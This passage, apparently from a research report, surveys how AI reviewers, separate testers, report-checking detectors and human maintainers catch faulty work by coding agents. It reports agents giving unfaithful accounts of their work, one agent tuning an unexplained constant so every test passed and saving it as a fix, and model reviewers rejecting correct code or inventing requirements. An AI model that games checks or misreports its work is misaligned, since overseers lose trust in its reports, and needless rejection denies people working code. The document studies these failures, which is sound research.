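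GPT-5.4, which labelled the sessions, could not determine the cause from the log. Errors like this often occur when new code expects a column that nobody has added to the existing database. Adding one extra IP address on the developer's system would have exposed the fault. The agent's ten items apparently didn't include that action, so rechecking them could not expose it.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving faulty work, as this agent did, and a false rejection is finding fault with correct work. Let f be the share of work that is faulty, a the share of faulty work that the reviewer accepts, and r the share of correct work that it rejects. Then:

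share of accepted work that is faulty = fa / (fa + (1 − f)(1 − r))

share of rejections that are wrong = (1 − f)r / ((1 − f)r + f(1 − a))

Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a reviewer accepts 30% of the faulty ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. It accepts 60 faulty programs and 720 correct ones, so 8% of accepted programs are faulty, down from 20% before review. It rejects 140 faulty programs and 80 correct ones, so 36% of its rejections are wrong. Both error rates matter, because a reviewer can bring either one to zero by accepting or rejecting every program.

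### Early findings on self-review

Researchers first studied self-review in models much weaker than today's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites two results from 2024. Huang and colleagues (not the AM-BENCH team) found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers in the same conversation without outside feedback. Panickssery and colleagues found that models favour text they generated.

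A third study from that year, by Olausson and colleagues, examined models repairing their own code. As Hamdi and colleagues summarise it, the gains were often modest once the computation used for repairs was counted. Repairs succeeded more often when the feedback came from a stronger model or a human programmer.

These weaknesses have two possible causes, which call for different remedies. A model reviewing its work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its context, which may bias it toward defending what it wrote. A fresh conversation removes that influence. The model also brings the same knowledge and habits to every conversation, and only a different reviewer can bring different ones.

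### The same conversation, a fresh start or another model

Song's experiment compares these options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the pieces under four arrangements, and three models from other developers each reviewed them with and without the original request. Each of these ten arrangements covered every piece three times, for 900 reviews in total. Song excluded 30 reviews with doubtful records and 14 failed calls.

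A program compared each reviewer's findings with the planted errors by location and keywords. In the table, F1 combines the two columns before it into one score, which is high only if the reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few other objections.

| Reviewer | Saw the request | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
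| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | no | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
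| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

Every arrangement missed at least 60% of the planted errors on average. Starting a new conversation made almost no difference to how many Claude found. GPT-5.4 found the most, but neither of its F1 scores is significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a new conversation. With only 30 pieces, the experiment could easily miss a real difference, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good. Only a second Claude review in the same conversation did significantly worse than Claude in a new conversation.

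Using a different model as the reviewer didn't help in itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored no higher than Claude did in a new conversation. The results fit the idea that a reviewer's ability matters more than its independence from the agent that wrote the code, but they don't prove it, because there was only one model at each level of ability.

### When did a second model help?

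Two reviewers with similar scores may find different errors, and then using both is worthwhile. In the first of the three runs, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in new conversations, and GPT-5.4 found 64 when given the same material. They had 35 in common, so together they found:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85 errors, or 56.7%.

Two Claude reviews in new conversations found 64 errors, or 42.7%. The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors to its 82 on the 29 pieces where every review succeeded. Chance could explain that gap. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

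Claude also found more errors in the first run (56) than in the other two (37 and 29). Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pairs always found more, but these combinations reuse the same reviews, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Song measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of errors both reviewers found by the number that either found. For the mixed pair in the first run, this is 35 / 85, or 41.2%. Averaged over all runs, two Claude reviews in new conversations overlapped by 52.2%. A review in the same conversation and one in a new conversation overlapped by 59.9%. So starting a new conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found, but switching to another model changed them somewhat.

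Even so, the two models' misses were not independent. If they had been, both models would have found the same 56 × 64 / 150, or about 24, errors, and together they would have found about 96. They actually found 35 of the same errors and 85 in total. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs.

The case for using a second model is weaker for code. On the ten Python pieces, Claude in a new conversation had the highest F1 score, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors in the code (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more objections that matched no planted error. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 with the request was far ahead, at 42.1% against 24.5%. Ten pieces of each kind are too few to support a general rule, and Song did not test these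 differences for significance.

Reviewers were particularly bad at noticing missing functionality. Claude in a new conversation found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functionality. GPT-5.4, given the request, found 58% and 21%. An omission leaves no faulty line to notice, which may be why the stronger reviewer found only slightly more of them. Missing functionality is the error type closest to an unmet requirement.

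### How far do these results apply to real mistakes?

Some of the study's records are weak. The Claude reviews survive only as transcribed summaries, and Song could not check them against the original outputs. GPT-5.4 worked through Codex, which can read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was. The matching program could also have treated the reviewers unequally, because it compared each finding with a Korean description and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first new-conversation run were in English.

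A more basic limitation is that the errors were planted. In Song's experiment, Claude inserted them on purpose after writing the pieces, so they did not come from a misunderstanding that the author and reviewer shared. When an agent sorts invoices by payment date because it misunderstood "newest", a reviewer that is the same model may well make the same mistake. A different reviewer should help most with such errors, so the study may underestimate the benefit of using one. A better test would collect faulty programs that agents had submitted as finished, then compare reviews by the same model with reviews by other models of similar ability.

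### Reviewers that reject correct code

The low detection rates in Song's experiment support the common view that model reviewers are too lenient. In an earlier study that Song cites, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave five evaluator models deliberately flawed answers. On average, the models missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. But two studies of short Python functions found that model reviewers were too strict.

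In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a function met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct version of the function and a faulty one. The models could only read the code and had no tests to run. The simplest prompt asked for a yes or no. A second prompt also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed one asked for a yes or no, followed by an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

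These are the error rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of hand-written programming problems:

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, detailed prompt | Faulty code accepted, yes or no only | Faulty code accepted, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
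| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The detailed prompt made all five models reject correct code more often on all three benchmarks. When asked only for an explanation, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 became much stricter, while Mistral Small 3.1 rejected correct code less often on every benchmark.

In the detailed prompt, the model gave its verdict before writing the explanation and the fix, so writing them could not have changed the verdict. The instruction to fix any faulty code apparently made the model more likely to say that the code was faulty. A request for a fix may have had a similar effect on the agents that made unnecessary edits to finished work.

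Even with the simplest prompt, a model can reject mostly working code when few of the functions it reviews are faulty. If one function in ten were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on the yes-or-no question would mean that about 71% of the functions it rejected actually worked. Fewer than 1% of the functions it accepted would be faulty, so its approval would still be useful.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by their stated reasons. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain. Another 13.2% involved mistaken claims about boundary cases, and 11.7% came from misreading the task.

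### Can a better prompt reduce false rejections?

The other study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same three benchmarks, but used only the correct code. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct functions when asked for a yes or no and 89.0% with the detailed prompt. These rates are well above the 2026 study's rates for the same model and benchmark, so the exact figures are unreliable. Both studies show the same trend, but they come from the same two researchers, and a replication by others would be stronger evidence.

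The 2025 study also tested two prompts that had the model compare the code with the requirement before giving a verdict. The first had the model list what the requirement obliges the code to do and then check each item. The second had it describe what the code should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. Neither prompt asked for a fix. The models accepted more correct code with these prompts than with the simple question in 14 of 18 comparisons. GPT-4o improved the most, accepting 85.4% of the correct HumanEval functions with the second prompt, up from 52.4% with the simple question.

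These prompts may have improved the models' judgement or only made the models more lenient. It is impossible to tell which from a study with no faulty code, because a model that always answers yes would score 100%.

Jin and Chen later proposed using the reviewer's own fix as evidence. If a model rejects a function and supplies a corrected version, a program can run both versions on tests. If the original passes, the tests don't support the objection. However, this check could dismiss a valid objection if the tests don't cover the fault.

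### Can a reviewer be too strict and too lenient at once?

Song counted how many specific errors a reviewer found, while Jin and Chen's over-rejection studies scored a single verdict on each function. In those studies, a model that rejects a faulty function for the wrong reason still gets credit, so a reviewer that is quick to reject code can have a low false acceptance rate without identifying what is wrong.

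The same reviewer can therefore make many unfounded objections and still miss the real fault. In Song's experiment, only about 20% to 35% of findings matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have identified real errors that nobody had planted, but others were clearly wrong. Of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings, a keyword search classed 187 as caused by gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

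The rates in the over-rejection studies don't transfer directly to current coding agents. Most of the models tested are old, and the functions they reviewed are short exercises. A coding agent can also run a program to test an objection before acting on it, which these reviewers could not do.

### A separate tester that decides when to submit

Hamdi and colleagues tried a reviewer that runs the code but never reads it. They used the same 17 finite element tasks as in their study of failed checks. One agent, the coder, wrote the program, and another, the tester, decided when it was good enough to submit.

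Both agents receive the task specification, but each has its own conversation history. The coder can run its code at most three times before it must send a version to the tester. The tester receives the compiled program, so it can run the program but not see the source code. It writes tests from the specification and can later revise or remove them. Every new version is run against all the tests the tester has kept.

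After each round, the tester sends the coder a written explanation and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. This makes it harder for the coder to write code that only satisfies particular tests. The coder can submit only with the tester's approval, at least one test, and all tests passing. It can't make a late change and submit it untested, which SimpleAgent's rules allowed.

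In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known solution with an error of about 10⁻¹¹, but that solution covered only a simple, uniform deformation. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected one formula, four still failed.

Astra then found that when the program moved the whole boundary sideways, a point inside moved by the wrong amount. Every point should move by the same amount in that case, because nothing should stretch or bend. Fable traced the fault to another formula and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 tests the tester had accumulated, and then the benchmark's checks.

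### How much did the tester add?

The best results came from GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester. Their score on Pass^3, the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed, was 88.8%. The highest score for a single agent in either harness was 78.8%, by Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands. But that comparison involves different models, and the two in the pair never worked alone in a harness. The closest available comparison is with their programs written in a single reply, without running any code:

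| Arrangement | Programs that were correct | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, single reply | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, single reply | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra as coder, Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as coder, GPT-6 Astra as tester | 88.2% | 84.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 without any tools scored slightly higher on Pass^3 than the best single agent in a harness, so some of the pair's 10-point lead over Claude Opus 5 may come from using stronger models. Letting the coder run its programs could explain another part of the lead, since that raised the average success rate of the six models that worked alone in the harnesses.

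The counts behind the percentages are small. In 85 runs of each arrangement, Claude Fable 5.1 produced 11 faulty programs alone, 10 with GPT-6 Astra as a tester, and 6 when it was the tester itself. A difference of five failures in 85 runs could be due to chance. The 17 tasks also include several versions of the same problems, so they provide less independent evidence than 17 different problems would.

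Claude Fable 5.1 had earlier scored highest of 15 models at writing programs, and GPT-6 Astra highest at writing tests, but the pair had fewer failures when Astra wrote the program and Fable tested it. This may also be chance, or testing a real program over several rounds may call for different skills from writing a set of tests in one reply.

Hamdi and colleagues call the trial exploratory. It changed five things at once: the models, the separation of conversations, the access to source code, the feedback and the right to submit. To find out which mattered, researchers would need to run each model alone in the same harness and then in both roles, with the same token budget. Pairing two copies of one model would be especially useful, because it would show how much a separate conversation helps when the reviewer's knowledge stays the same.

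The tester also approved 16 faulty programs in 170 runs across both pairings. Its approval ends the run, so these programs were accepted as finished. Both agents had detailed specifications, so most of what the tester needed to check was already in writing.

### Checking the report against the record

A reviewer can also check an agent's report of its own work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this. It receives the report and the recorded session up to that point, picks out claims it can check, and compares them with the record. Its instructions use the categories of unfaithful claims from the same study, such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version. It returns a verdict and supporting excerpts for each claim it checks.

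Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had the same material and could search the session, but whose only instruction was the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both used GPT-6 Astra. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. One researcher labeled the claims and another verified the labels.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
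| Unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and the baseline roughly 195. FaithDetector also raised about half as many false alarms as the baseline, so it didn't catch more unfaithful claims simply by flagging claims more readily. In one report, an agent said it had added a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the baseline missed.

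In one false alarm, an agent said an installation command had created a certain file. The command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but the agent never checked that the file existed. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the researchers accepted it.

The same model did much better here with detailed instructions, whereas detailed prompts made reviewers worse in the over-rejection studies. One difference is that FaithDetector had a record to check each suspicion against. Another is that its instructions called for evidence rather than a repair. The comparison can't show which part of the method produced the gain. The researchers also developed both the categories and the labels, so the detector may do less well on another team's labels.

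FaithDetector checks the agent's report against the session record, but doesn't check whether the work meets the request. In the invoice example, the agent read a function that returns fifty invoices at a time, so a careful check of the record could cast doubt on its claim that the export works. But nothing in the session mentions that the company bills in fractions of a cent, so the detector can't identify the rounded amounts as wrong. A report that merely described the rounding would be faithful.

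### Rules that decide when a run may end

A review has no effect if the agent can ignore it and stop anyway. A harness can prevent this by requiring a check to pass before the run ends. SimpleAgent, for example, requires the last code execution to finish without an error. This rule is easy to enforce but weak, and 146 faulty programs satisfied it.

Claude Code has a command that keeps the agent working until a condition the user sets is met, for example that all tests pass. But if the agent wrote those tests, it can meet the condition with tests that repeat its misreading of the task, or by changing a test that fails. Tests that someone else wrote and the agent can't edit are a better basis for the condition.

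Where a program can't check the goal, a separate evaluator can judge it. The tester in the finite element trial had this role, with the task specification as the stated goal. Such an evaluator can make both kinds of review error, and it has more opportunities to make them when the agent keeps resubmitting. If it accepts a faulty program with probability a on each attempt, and the agent never fixes the fault, the chance that the program gets through within k attempts is:

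1 − (1 − a)^k.

When a is 5%, this is 40% after ten attempts. If the evaluator rejects correct work with probability r, it will reject a correct program an average of r / (1 − r) times before passing it. That is one rejection for every three correct programs when r is 25%, and one and a half per program when r is 60%. Each rejection gives the agent a reason to change correct code. Both formulas assume independent verdicts. A reviewer that repeats the same mistaken judgement each time would instead accept a fault on the first attempt or reject correct work indefinitely.

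An agent also needs a way to stop when it can't pass a required check. Agents on blocked tasks often worked until their budgets ran out when they had no clear alternative, and a check that can't be passed could have the same effect. The finite element trial limited the tester to 50 versions of the program. Claude Code's optional caps on turns and spending can serve the same purpose.

### Why a gap in the goal survives the check

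Even a perfect evaluator can enforce only the goal it has. Let G be the set of requirements in the stated goal, and let R and M again be everything required and everything the work satisfies. A perfect check guarantees that:

G ⊆ M.

A task is complete only when the work meets every requirement. Passing a review establishes this only if the review criteria include all of those requirements, because any requirement left out goes unchecked, whoever the reviewer is.

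Suppose the user in the invoice example asks the agent to continue until all tests pass and the export has the right columns, dates and order. The agent's first version meets that condition even though the file contains only 50 of a customer's 120 invoices. A different model acting as evaluator would approve it too, because the file meets every requirement stated in the goal.

The user could also ask the evaluator to look for unstated requirements. This might catch the missing invoices, since a competent reviewer can infer that an export should be complete. But reviewers in Song's experiment found only about a fifth of the missing functionality, and added requirements were the second most common reason for false rejections in Jin and Chen's 2026 study. Without knowledge of the company, an evaluator can't reliably tell a requirement everyone there takes for granted from one it has made up.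 The people who maintain or use the software may have that knowledge.

A well-chosen condition can still catch faults that the user didn't foresee. For example, the user could require the exported amounts to add up exactly to the total in the company's accounts. On an account with several pages of invoices and some fractional amounts, the agent's file would fail this check, even if the user had never heard of the page limit or the rounding. The check works because the accounts provide the correct total independently of the agent, and the user only needs to know that the two totals should match.

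## What do maintainers and domain experts catch that tests do not?

A maintainer is a developer who decides which changes go into a software project. Maintainers know how the project documents its functions, which other code depends on a given part, and often why someone asked for a change. Experts in a field such as accounting or physics also bring knowledge from outside the code. When researchers had maintainers and experts judge agents' work, these reviewers rejected much of it, including code that had passed every test.

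### Four maintainers and 296 patches

The most detailed comparison of tests with maintainers' judgement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In March 2026, it published the verdicts of four active maintainers on 296 patches agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a tool for building documentation) and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

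The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five are older than the models in Multi-step SWE, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This probably lowered the agents' acceptance rate very little, because in a side check on 27 tasks, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

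METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, some of them years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written which patch. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches anyway, since their own projects contain them. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready.

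The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favoured the agents.

### Adjusting for strict maintainers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divides the share of an agent's patches that maintainers would merge, m, by the share of human patches that they would merge, h:

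adjusted merge rate = m / h.

If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 34% divided by the 68% rate for human patches, or 50%. An agent that matched the human rate would score 100%.

The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If A is the average share of patches that passed the tests and M the average share that maintainers would merge, then:

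A − M = 34.9 and A − M / 0.68 = 24.2.

This gives an A of about 58% and an M of about 23%, or 33% after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. So maintainers would reject about 42% of the patches that passed the tests, even with that adjustment. METR describes this as roughly half.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people, and that they never accept a bad one. If they accept bad patches with probability b, the share of good patches is:

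(m − b) / (h − b).

If maintainers merge 10% of bad patches, a merge rate of 34% means that 41% of the agent's patches are good, not 50%. The adjusted rates may therefore somewhat overstate how many of the agents' patches are good.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would shrink to about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and grow to about 30 with a baseline of 81%. In either case, the test pass rate overstates how often a maintainer would accept the work.

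### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The mildest reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that breaks the project's standards. More seriously, some patches fixed the reported problem but broke other code. Others had core failures, meaning they did not fix the problem or contained bugs of their own. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, core failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

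The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

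If the agent reported the work as done, a core failure is a false completion by any standard. Rejections for style are harder to classify. Following a project's conventions is an implicit requirement for anyone who contributes to scikit-learn, but someone who wants a script to use for one afternoon may not care how it looks. The 24-point gap therefore measures readiness for these particular projects and would probably be smaller for users who only need working code.

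The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear from the data how much their gaps reflect the project's standards and how much they reflect the reviewer's taste.

METR does not claim that its results show a fundamental limit on agents. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise its patch after a review, whereas human contributors usually revise theirs in response to maintainers' feedback. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that even large gaps close fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. The study gives little evidence about whether this gap will close. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not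 significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank when METR included only models that led the field when they were released.

### An earlier test with five kinds of failure

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was a smaller forerunner of the maintainer study. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

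METR's researchers then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks, looking for five kinds of failure. A submission was ready to merge only if it had none of them. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Type of failure | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for major parts of the work | 91% | 100% |
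| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Still, they had almost as many problems outside the core function as the submissions that failed. Nearly all 15 submissions lacked adequate tests, so the maintainers in the 2026 study would probably have rejected even more patches if METR had not asked them to overlook missing tests.

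In one task, the agent wrote a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. The function passed all 26 of the developers' tests, but the agent had ignored an existing function that counts characters, added needless checks, and left the documentation and its own tests incomplete. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this. The average for the four passing submissions was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. These are rough guesses by METR's researchers, who did not maintain the projects.

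In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the developers' version returned nothing. No test covered the difference. METR did not count this against the agent, because the request did not specify whether the function should return the list.

### Experts reject two research papers

No test suite can settle whether a research question has been answered well, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had already worked on the same questions for months. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the result like a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

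Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They were impressed that the agents had run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble, and they found the initial ideas similar to their own. They objected to the agents' choice of evidence and the conclusions the agents drew from it.

One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent chose five traits, including "cheerful" and "formal". The reviewer objected that these looked hand-picked, even though established sets of traits exist in psychology. He also found the main measurement close to circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. The score could rise without any deeper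 change in the model. The paper also reported, as its main result, that its method did no better than an existing one, which left the method's purpose unclear.

For the other question, the agent had to develop a detector that warns users when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He thought the detector that the agent recommended instead was either an existing method or part of one. On real data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

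These papers were not strictly false completions, because the agents reported when they handed in their drafts that their own reviews still recommended a weak rejection. Those reviews, written by a separate copy of the model, had also raised many of the experts' points, but they listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The experts mainly added a judgment of which problems mattered most.

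The agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove good judgement, since both papers were bad.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also solved the problems their own way and were co-authors of the study, which might have made them harsher. A repeat of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar failings, so these were not limited to one model or harness.

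### A correction that passed every test

A physics expert rejected a result even though it matched the output of a trusted program. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code over 57 sessions as it wrote software to predict how galaxies cluster. The expected outputs for the tests came from CLASS-PT, an established program, rather than from the agent.

Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the spacing of galaxies, and later motions of matter blur it. Late in the project, two of the nine results still differed from CLASS-PT by 1% to 2% near this ripple. The agent tried different multipliers for one term in the formula and found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%. All tests passed, and the agent saved this version as a finished fix.

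The physicist asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory. The agent confirmed that the number appeared nowhere in CLASS-PT and that no derivation produced it. The number fitted one set of assumptions about the universe and would have given wrong predictions under others. The actual error was in the agent's formula, which ignored that the blurring depends on the observer's viewing angle. Changing three lines of code fixed this, and all nine results then passed without any tuned number.

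From the beginning, the project's written rules had banned corrections tuned to pass a test. The agent did not flag 0.27 as a violation because it treated the number as an adjustable part of an existing formula. The rules also called for tests under several sets of assumptions, but those tests did not catch the problem. The physicist's question exposed the number, as did a check that set the multiplier to zero, which pushed other errors back above 1%.

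The same fact about direction had already solved a longer-running problem. The agent had spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent direction-dependent blurring. Its tests were failing, so it had no reason to claim success, but it kept adjusting the coefficients even after a general request to reconsider the design. Once the physicist named the missing effect, the agent rebuilt the calculation in a single session, and errors fell from 8–86% to 1–2%.

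This evidence comes from one project, described by the physicist who supervised it. He stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the account can't show how often his judgement would have been wrong. The agent also solved 10 of the 15 recorded problems without his help. But the case shows that a good oracle can leave a fault undetected if the agent tunes its code to the cases the oracle covers. Similarly, many of the faulty finite element programs had passed tests that covered too few situations.

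### What kinds of knowledge did the experts supply?

The objections in these studies draw on four kinds of knowledge:

| Kind of knowledge | What the expert noticed | Where someone could have recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Project conventions | The agent rewrote something the project already had | Contribution rules, automatic formatting checks |
| Effects elsewhere in the system | A patch solved the reported problem but broke other code | Tests of the dependent code, notes on what depends on what |
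| Facts of the field | The blurring of the ripple depends on direction | The specification |
| Purpose of the request | A new method offered nothing that an existing one lacked | The request |

Reviewers often share their knowledge of a project by pointing contributors to code outside the change. In one example from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), an agent had edited instructions for evaluating data, and a reviewer recommended a different function already in the project because more people use it. Farrag's program found references to existing code outside the change in 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, and it probably missed many others. Such references are more common in larger projects, whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request. This suggests that both agents and people need help navigating a large project when they are new to it.

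Agents seem to have persistent difficulty with domain knowledge in scientific software. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) sorts agents' errors on 119 tasks by cause. Every agent tested made at least 15 errors that came from a wrong or incomplete scientific concept.

### Which of it could have been written down?

Project conventions are the easiest of these requirements to record, and a program can check many of them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) contains 823 automatic checks based on projects' contribution rules. Two people audited a sample of 150, and their verdicts suggest that about 87% of the checks capture their rule correctly.

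Agents can still break written rules, as one did with the IMAP standard. In its 2025 study, METR told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, but 11 of the 15 submissions had formatting or typing errors. Both research papers exceeded a nine-page limit. Farrag also cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that files of project instructions hardly changed agents' success on benchmark tasks but raised the cost. Having a harness enforce page limits and formatting automatically would be more reliable than adding another instruction.

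The ban on tuned corrections is harder to enforce because a program can't easily tell a tuned number from a legitimate one. Nguyen suggests making his two questions a required step. Whenever the agent introduces an adjustable number, it would have to name the theoretical quantity the number represents, and the harness would rerun the tests with that number set to an extreme value.

Maintainers can record only some of the ways a change might affect the rest of the system. They can add a test for each dependency they know about, and an agent can search for code that calls the function it is changing. Neither method catches a dependency that nobody has noticed, and maintainers have to update the tests as the project grows.

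The hard part of using domain knowledge is often knowing which fact applies. The agent had read the part of CLASS-PT that contained the direction-dependent formula early in its work, but it used a simpler part as its model and did not connect the formula with its failing tests. A written source can also be wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that built a model of how a damaged material traps tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The agent worked from a paper that left out the term for tritium escaping as the damage heals, so its program left out the term too and overestimated the trapped amount. Recognizing that the formula was incomplete required knowledge of the physics.

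People could often state the purpose of a request in one sentence. The researchers did so in the detector task, asking for a contribution that depends on what is special about that type of model, but the agent recommended a detector that uses only the model's predictions and would work with other models too. In the personality task, the reviewer remarked privately that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which was to create a space of traits that could guide future training. The request did not mention that goal, so it would be unfair to count this as the agent's failure, and he left it out of his formal objections.

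All of these judgements benefit from hindsight. Researchers could measure how much knowledge experts can supply in advance by asking them to list their requirements before the agent starts, then counting how many of their later objections the list covered.

### How reliable are the experts?

The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches that their own projects had merged. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but standards can also rise over time, and the original decision to merge may have been wrong. The maintainers rated the human patches, including those they rejected, as 90% ready on average, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch doesn't work, particularly when the stated reason is style.

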